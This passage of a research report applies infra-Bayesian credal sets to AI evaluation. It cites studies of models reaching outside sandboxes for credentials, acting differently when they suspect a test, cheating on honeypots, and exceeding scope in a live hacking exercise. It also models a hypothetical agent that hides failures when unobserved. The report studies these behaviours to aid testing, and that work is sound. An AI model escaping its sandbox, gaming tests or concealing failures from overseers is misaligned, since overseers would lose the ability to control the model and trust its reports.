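A more informative hypothesis can exclude such a habit without describing the bits exactly. Suppose instead that the bits are 0 at every position divisible by a square number greater than 1 and 1 everywhere else, and that the agent wastes a point in every round while this pattern lasts. Suppose the agent also has the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, with the rest left open. For an agent that never wastes a point, the worst case under this hypothesis is a 1 at every open position. Open positions make up 66.7 percent of the total, so the benchmark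 is a loss of 6.67 points per round. The actual pattern has 60.8 percent 1s, so the agent loses 6.08 points per round from the bits and 7.08 with the habit. This is 0.41 points per round worse than the benchmark, so a learner with low regret under this hypothesis can't have the habit. Matolcsi considered this the main hope of the approach, because a hypothesis that explains most of an agent's good luck may be enough.

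The difficulty returns if too much of the luck is unexplained. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If enough good things happen that its hypotheses don't predict, its total payoff rises above the benchmark, and low regret no longer rules out touching the stove. Matolcsi looked for a hypothesis that would solve this, such as that events unrelated to the stove lower the agent's payoff by at most a certain amount on average. If the average is over a fixed number of rounds, ever longer runs of good and bad luck can make every such hypothesis false, much as the doubling runs did for the coin reasoner's hypotheses. If the average is over the agent's lifetime, the hypothesis has to depend on how long the agent will live. But allowing hypotheses of that kind would also allow the hypothesis that a stove burns the agent for half its life and then starts turning things to gold.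 The agent could test that only by burning itself for half its life.

Kosoy replied that natural low-regret algorithms, like UCB, follow the best policy for some hypothesis that is still plausible, so they would touch the stove only if a plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. She also suggested that some exploration may be unavoidable, since an agent with a rich enough set of hypotheses can never be sure that touching the stove has no benefits. Her reply defends those algorithms well, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee. Kosoy considered several stronger requirements and found problems with them. The bounds from 2024 and 2025 use regret from the maximin value, so Matolcsi's objection still applies to them.

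He complains in his critical review that infra-Bayesianism had many definitions and conjectures but very few proved advantages over AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment. He also notes that it has no answer to traps, and that learning is slow when the class of hypotheses is very broad. In the discussion, Kosoy replied by pointing to games like Newcomb's problem. When such games repeat, standard reinforcement learners can fail to reach the best payoff, but an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the game meets the pseudocausality condition. She also mentioned her forthcoming work on bandits.

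That work became the 2024 thesis, and together with the 2025 paper it largely answers the complaint about missing regret bounds. Kosoy and Pathak's learner partly answers the concern about computation, and Aryal and colleagues have since produced an implementation for small problems. The problem of traps remains unsolved. Kosoy also acknowledged in the discussion that nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for general partial hypotheses with hidden states. The 2025 bound for decision processes assumes that the agent can see which state it is in, so it doesn't fill this gap.

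Matolcsi's strongest criticism was of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which an agent's values depend on which computations the universe runs. Its mathematics doesn't allow any event to have negative value, so an agent would accept the creation of any amount of suffering in exchange for an ice cream. He considered the extension a failure for this reason. In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a version named for dropping the principle behind this result. The regret bounds don't depend on the extension.

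### Systems built from large language models

Matolcsi also doubted that better theories of ideal agents would help with real AI systems. He expected the first dangerous systems to be collections of rough heuristics, and argued that a mathematical theory of rational choice would have done little to help British generals predict Napoleon. The case for studying ideal agents is that successful systems often approximate something simpler. For example, a chess program's calculations are hard to follow, but if one can prove that perfect play avoids a certain trap, one can expect a strong program to avoid it too. How much the theory helps depends on how closely an AI system resembles the ideal by the time it becomes dangerous, and the regret bounds provide no evidence about that.

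In a later online discussion, one researcher expected that an implementation of infra-Bayesianism that could compete with large language models would be a modest change to existing methods. Developers might alter the objective or the optimizer in reinforcement learning, or the software around the model, so that the system generalizes more cautiously. The researcher didn't see how infra-Bayesianism would improve pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and already picks up ways of learning from context. On this view, developers would borrow the idea of pessimism under uncertainty, but few of the theorems would still apply.

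The researcher also doubted that results for environments without traps have much to do with building a safe language-model agent. This is a serious objection, because an agent that can send emails or change live software can easily do irreversible things. The number of possible actions is another obstacle, because Estimations to Decisions needs a forecast for each one, and even a short written reply can take an astronomical number of forms. Grouping the replies into a few types would make the calculation possible, but any guarantee would then cover only the choice between types.

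Kosoy replied that she doesn't consider a safer language-model agent a viable route to aligned AI. She wants to develop the theory of agents first, so that engineers can use it as they use information theory to design communication systems. She declined to discuss heuristic implementations in public because she thought spreading the ideas might be dangerous. Her strategy depends on having time. She thought no method was likely to reduce the risk noticeably within two years, but that more likely than not over 15 years remained.

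Another participant thought the first researcher was considering too few options. Reinforcement learning on whole chains of reasoning resembles model-free learning, in which an agent reinforces whatever worked without building an explicit model of its environment. The participant suggested neural networks close to current ones that work more like model-based learners, with a separate model of the world that people could inspect. Partial hypotheses would fit more naturally into such a system because they are claims about the environment. The participant called the idea very speculative, and the first researcher doubted that it could catch up with language models quickly.

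## Whether partial hypotheses suit claims about what an AI system is disposed to do

The regret bounds concern learners that act on partial hypotheses. People who assess AI systems could also use such hypotheses more simply, to record what their tests have shown about a system's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave in various kinds of situation. Hardly any published work does this. Appel and Kosoy suggest using sets of distributions to describe the people around a household robot, the drivers around a self-driving car, and the traders who try to profit from an AI's investment strategy. In each case the AI system is the learner, and the sets describe its surroundings. Arguments below without a named author are therefore new to this report.

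### A sandbox test written as a credal set

An AI agent often works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe how the AI company Anthropic tests whether its Claude models respect those limits. The test gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help with the task. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, says there are more than 1,700 scenarios across 26 kinds of weakened sandbox. The task descriptions may stress urgency, but they contain no request or permission to leave the sandbox.

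Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also found that its newest models reached outside the sandbox 21 to 32 percent of the time and misused what they found there 0.6 to 1.6 percent of the time, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*.

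Suppose Mythos 5.2 went through 1,700 scenarios once each. The Wilson interval for 3.1 percent then runs from 2.4 to 4.0 percent. To turn this into a partial hypothesis, let each round be a scenario drawn at random from the collection, and let the outcome record both the scenario and what the model did. The credal set contains every distribution that makes all scenarios equally likely and gives the use of outside resources an overall probability between 0.024 and 0.040. It has these consequences:

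| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Use of outside resources in a random scenario | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| The same, in a group of sandboxes that supplies a quarter of the scenarios | 0 | 0.16 |
| The same, in one of 26 equally common kinds of sandbox | 0 | 1 |
| The same, when the system prompt explains the sandbox's rules | 0 | 1 |
| The same, in a customer's own sandbox | 0 | 1 |
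| A warning to the user about the weakness | 0 | 1 |

A customer can't tell from the overall rate how often the model uses outside resources in any particular kind of sandbox. A model that used them in 80 percent of the scenarios for one kind, and in none for the other 25 kinds, would also score 3.1 percent. The interval is also too narrow, because scenarios that share a sandbox aren't independent.

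The row about the system prompt matters because the prompt can change how often models reach outside the sandbox. Anthropic tried describing the sandbox and its limits in the prompt, and telling the model to stop and report when it lacked permission. According to 杨, models then reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 percent less often, and the rate for the newest models fell to about 2 percent or less. A claim about deployments with such a prompt therefore needs its own credal set, with numbers from a test that used one.

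The result also doesn't show how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Help Net Security reports that it voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from a separate automated audit that used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity. In 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the audit found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic did not estimate the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior.

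### Accounts of behavior that cover some situations

Explanations of a model's behavior can be partial too. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents at OpenAI respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models in the study handled these situations worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. They suggest this is because a model's behavior in a test depends on what it thinks the test is about. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it an objective for the test shifted its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect objectives having opposite effects.

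*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that reason about what the grader wants and search for files with names like "grader.py". Evaluation awareness appeared in 1 to 2 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for some experimental models. Covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added awareness. On this account, some good behavior occurs because the model believes a grader is present.

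Each account translates into an ordering of two probabilities. For Hsu and Arnesen, the success rate with the correct objective is at least as high as with an incorrect one. For Hobbhahn, covert harm is at least as likely without awareness as with it. The pairs of probabilities that satisfy such an ordering form a convex set, since averaging two of these pairs preserves the order. But separate credal sets for each input can't express this link between the two probabilities.

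The orderings don't determine the success rates. The first holds whether the rates are 20 and 10 percent or 99 and 98 percent. Neither ordering gives a rate for ordinary use, and extrapolating from the two accounts could lead to opposite conclusions. Hsu and Arnesen's six models did better outside tests, whereas Hobbhahn's evidence suggests that a model that stops suspecting a test may do worse.

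### Why the format fits

The claims in these sources are partial as stated. Anthropic cautioned that Siren's results come from particular test environments and aren't the probabilities of the same behavior in real use. A credal set includes that caution in the hypothesis by allowing a range of probabilities there. A single distribution requires one number for the customer's sandbox, and the obvious choice is the 3.1 percent from the test.

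Invented numbers can also mislead a tester about the behavior under study. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy described a Bayesian with a correct hypothesis about the even-numbered bits of a sequence but none about the odd ones. Errors on the odd bits can keep the Bayesian from converging to the truth about the even ones.

The same thing can happen with the coding agent. Suppose a tester wants to know whether it discloses 90 or 70 percent of its failures, and has to complete both hypotheses with a guess about the language of its replies. The tester guesses that 99 percent of replies are in English under the 90 percent hypothesis and 80 percent under the 70 percent hypothesis, and treats language and disclosure as independent in both. The agent discloses 18 of 20 failures and writes 16 of the 20 replies in English. On disclosure alone, the evidence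 favors the 90 percent hypothesis by a factor of about ten. With the guesses about language included, it favors the 70 percent hypothesis by a factor of about 500, and more data of the same kind will make the mistake worse. Claims A and B don't mention language, so the four replies in other languages don't affect the comparison between them.

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its developer, unlike a weather forecaster, therefore already has an exactly true distribution for the model's next output, given the text that came before. But the developer has no way to survey all the inputs, which depend on users, files and tools that the model's code doesn't describe.

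Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used the exact part at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of these replies that showed misbehavior to forecast the new model's rate after release. Across 60 comparisons covering 20 kinds of misbehavior and three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 turns, 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7.

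When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error for GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones, such as tools whose state they couldn't reproduce. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This favors a mixed hypothesis like the one for the household robot, with exact probabilities for the model and a set of distributions for its surroundings. It also means the argument from non-realizability applies to the system in use but is much weaker for a single reply to a known prompt.

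Test results also need a format in which several claims can be true at once. In a hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 live internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Wilson interval for that rate is 11 to 35 percent. In Siren, the same model misused outside resources in 25.8 percent of scenarios. A reader can accept both results in full because they constrain different inputs, and asserting them together only means intersecting two sets.

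Finally, a claim need not be penalized for questions it doesn't address. In the Robust Universal Estimator, a bettor neither gains nor loses on such questions, although the infra-Bayesian update is less neutral. A researcher whose account keeps failing can abuse this lenience by restricting the account to fewer and fewer situations. The restricted account may be true, but it supports fewer decisions. A tester who uses lower expectations will notice this as soon as a decision falls outside the account's scope.

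### Deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised

The most serious difficulty is that a test result doesn't constrain behavior in untested situations unless another claim links the two, and a decision can depend heavily on that link.

Suppose the tester has established that the coding agent discloses its failures with probability at least 0.9 on tested tasks, and now has to decide whether to let it work unsupervised on other tasks. For each failed task, unsupervised use pays 1 if the agent discloses the failure and −5 if it conceals it. Supervising the agent pays 0. If the probability of disclosure is p, unsupervised use has an expected payoff of

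p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5.

This is positive only if p is above 5/6, or about 0.833. On the tested tasks the lower expectation is 0.4, so the agent could do those alone. For untested tasks, the answer depends on the linking claim:

| Linking claim | Lowest probability of disclosure on untested tasks | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −5 |
| Concealment is at most five times as likely as on tested tasks | 0.5 | −2 |
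| The two rates differ by at most 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| The two rates differ by at most 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Disclosure is at least as likely as on tested tasks | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Without a link, applying the maximin rule means assuming that the agent conceals everything, so the pessimism objection applies again. With a link, the decision depends on whether the rates can differ by more than about 0.067, which testing on the original tasks cannot show.

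A Bayesian has a version of the same problem. Suppose the Bayesian takes the tested rate to be exactly 0.9 and puts a prior on the gap, the amount by which the untested rate is lower. The expected payoff is then 0.4 − 6 × (the average gap), so the Bayesian lets the agent work alone if the average gap is below 0.067. If all gaps from 0 to 0.1 are equally likely, the average is 0.05 and the expected payoff is 0.1, so the Bayesian lets the agent work alone. A maximin tester who knows only that the rates differ by at most 0.1 does not.

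The prior can also tip the decision the other way. A Bayesian who is 93 percent sure that there is no gap, and sees a 7 percent chance that the agent conceals everything when unsupervised, expects a payoff of about 0.02 and accepts. Raising the 7 percent to 8 percent lowers the expected payoff to about −0.03, so the Bayesian declines. Results from supervised tests can't settle whether 7 or 8 percent is right. If the Bayesian instead treats the untested rate as unrelated to the tested one, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, the expected payoff is −2.

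An infra-Bayesian can also use weights. If the claim that the rates differ by at most 0.05 gets weight w and the hypothesis with no link gets the rest, the score is 0.1w − 5(1 − w), which is positive only if w is above 98 percent. Both methods therefore need a linking assumption from outside the test data. The Bayesian assumes an average, and the infra-Bayesian assumes a bound that must be certain or almost certain. A bound is easier to state and refute, but an average is more useful to someone with a record of past gaps, such as the 60 comparisons between forecasts and outcomes at OpenAI. A bound that covered that whole record would have to allow for the miss by a factor of 21.

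### Where a linking claim can come from

Robust planning already uses linking claims. Appel and Kosoy explain that researchers in that field usually train an agent in a simulation, then plan for every environment within some distance of the simulation. The linking claim is that the real world lies within that distance. It is useful only if the simulation is accurate enough, and Appel and Kosoy developed their approach for cases where no such simulation is available.

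The behavior of earlier models is one source of evidence about what a language model is disposed to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on this evidence to argue that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report also cites experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training that the current models received, and direct assessment of their alignment. It acknowledges that a model's propensities might change suddenly with scale.

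A small experiment gives an example of a sudden change, though it can't show whether scale was the cause. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a task it could cheat on, then repeated the task with an added line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it had reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 percent. A tester who had measured Fable 5.1 and concluded that such a cue changes behavior by at most 0.05 would have been wrong about Fable 5.2, whose cheating rate fell by 0.27. If the disclosure rate in the decision above fell by the same amount, from 0.9 to 0.63, unsupervised use would lose 1.22 per failure on average.

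The result comes from a few days' work in a single environment, and its author calls it tentative. But it concerns the same underlying model as the sandbox result, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards. Going from Mythos to Fable still requires a small linking claim, though there is good reason to accept it.

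The direction of the gap between tests and production matters as much as its size, because only a fall in disclosure hurts the tester. Hsu and Arnesen's six models all did better in production than in tests. If that pattern were reliable, the last row of the table would apply, and the agent could work alone. But Fable 5.2 and Hobbhahn's models are counterexamples, so a tester would have to establish the direction for the particular model and behavior.

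Test data can supply part of the link if researchers can identify the runs in which the model suspected a test. Suppose that this happened in a share s of the runs, and that unsupervised work resembles the runs without suspicion. The agent concealed at most 10 percent of its failures overall. In the worst case, all the concealments happened in the runs without suspicion, which makes the rate there 0.1/(1 − s). With s at 20 percent, this rate is 12.5 percent, and unsupervised use has a lower expectation of 0.25. It breaks even when s is 40 percent. At 43 percent, the figure from Mythos 5.2's audit, the lower expectation is −0.05. At 90 percent, the bound on concealment reaches 100 percent, so the test results no longer limit how much the agent might conceal in unsupervised use. As models become suspicious more often, the same test results therefore support weaker conclusions about ordinary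 use, even if suspicion never changes what a model does. The calculation also assumes that the tools detect every instance of suspicion.

Random checks of real work give a firmer link. The tester lets the agent work unsupervised, then picks some sessions at random and examines them thoroughly enough to find concealed failures. If the agent can't predict which sessions the tester will pick, its true disclosure rate is the same in checked and unchecked sessions. If the agent disclosed all 20 failures in the checked sessions, the lower end of the Wilson interval would be 0.84, just above the break-even point of 0.833. However, the tester has to accept the risk before getting the evidence, and assume the agent will keep behaving as it has so far. That may be acceptable when a concealed failure means a loss of 5, but not when one session could do permanent damage, a case the regret bounds also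 exclude.

### Motives that agree on every test

Two accounts of an agent's motives can make the same predictions for every possible test. Suppose that under the first, the coding agent is candid and discloses failures with probability at least 0.9 in every situation. Under the second, it is cautious and discloses them with probability at least 0.9 when the situation could be a test, but at most 0.1 when it couldn't. The two credal sets are identical for every test, so a betting market would treat the accounts alike and no result would favor either.

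This matters more because tests can't reproduce real use perfectly. A test has to be safe, whereas an agent with real responsibilities has some power to cause harm. A capable agent might recognize that difference even in an otherwise perfect imitation, and it would only need to recognize some of the real situations in which misbehavior would benefit it.

A milder version of this happened with Fable 5.2. On a set of honeypots, tasks designed to tempt a model to cheat, it cheated about 10 percent of the time overall, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. In most environments it hardly ever cheated. peralice briefly thought Anthropic might have solved the problem. The model then exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a honeypot. Until then, general honesty and an ability to recognize honeypots had explained the results about equally well.

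No method can separate two accounts using only observations on which they agree. Bayes' rule would also leave their relative probability unchanged from the prior. Researchers have to find an observation that the two accounts treat differently, for example by adding or removing a cue, or by examining the model's internal activity. Partial hypotheses help somewhat in practice, because comparing the two sets for each input shows where the accounts conflict and therefore which experiments are worth running. If the accounts conflict only in real, high-stakes situations, the framework has no remedy.

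A tester who can't tell the two accounts apart will want to assert that one or the other is true. That claim isn't convex, so the tester has to keep two hypotheses and give them weights. In the decision about unsupervised use, the guaranteed value is 0.4 under the candid hypothesis and −5 under the cautious one, so the agent works alone only if the candid hypothesis has a weight above 92.6 percent. Credal sets make no difference here, because a Bayesian who thought the only possibilities were complete candor on the tested pattern and complete concealment would use the same threshold.

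### Bounding behavior and explaining it

A disposition is usually supposed to explain behavior as well as limit it. Calling a glass fragile means that something about its structure makes it break easily, whereas a credal set contains only the limits on how often it breaks. Anthropic provided both kinds of information in September 2026, when it disclosed that certain unwanted actions had occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored, and that they were aimed at finishing the user's task and not at any independent goal. The percentage translates directly into a credal set for monitored completions, but the statement about what the actions were aimed at does not.

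Much of an explanation's practical value can still be expressed as bounds. If the model took the actions to finish the task, it should take them less often when it has a permitted way to finish. This prediction orders two inputs by how often the actions occur, like the one Hsu and Arnesen tested by changing the stated objective. An explanation also gives a reason to expect some untested situations to resemble the tested ones, so it can supply linking claims. If a developer wants to know which changes to a model's training would stop the behavior, the inputs can include those changes.

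Even with this reply, two explanations count as one partial hypothesis if they imply the same bounds for every input, including every change to the training. This doesn't matter to a tester who only has to decide whether to use the agent, but someone who wants to know whether the agent is trying to deceive people may still feel that the question is unanswered.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the extension that Matolcsi criticized, does include a definition of having a goal. Kosoy explained to Filan that its hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, and that an agent finds itself by looking for places where its own source code is running. An observer can study another program in the same way. Under Kosoy's definition, the observer imagines replacing the program with randomly chosen alternatives and calculates what fraction of them would achieve a given goal at least as well. If the fraction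 is one in a million, the program scores about 20 bits for that goal, because a million is roughly 2 to the 20th power. The observer then subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the goal, so a long goal contrived to fit the program's behavior scores low. This definition could assign different goals to the candid and cautious agents even if they behaved identically in every test, because the calculation covers everything a program would do in any situation. That breadth also makes the definition impractical, since the observer needs the program's code and a hypothesis about the whole universe, and nobody knows how to do the calculation for a large language model.
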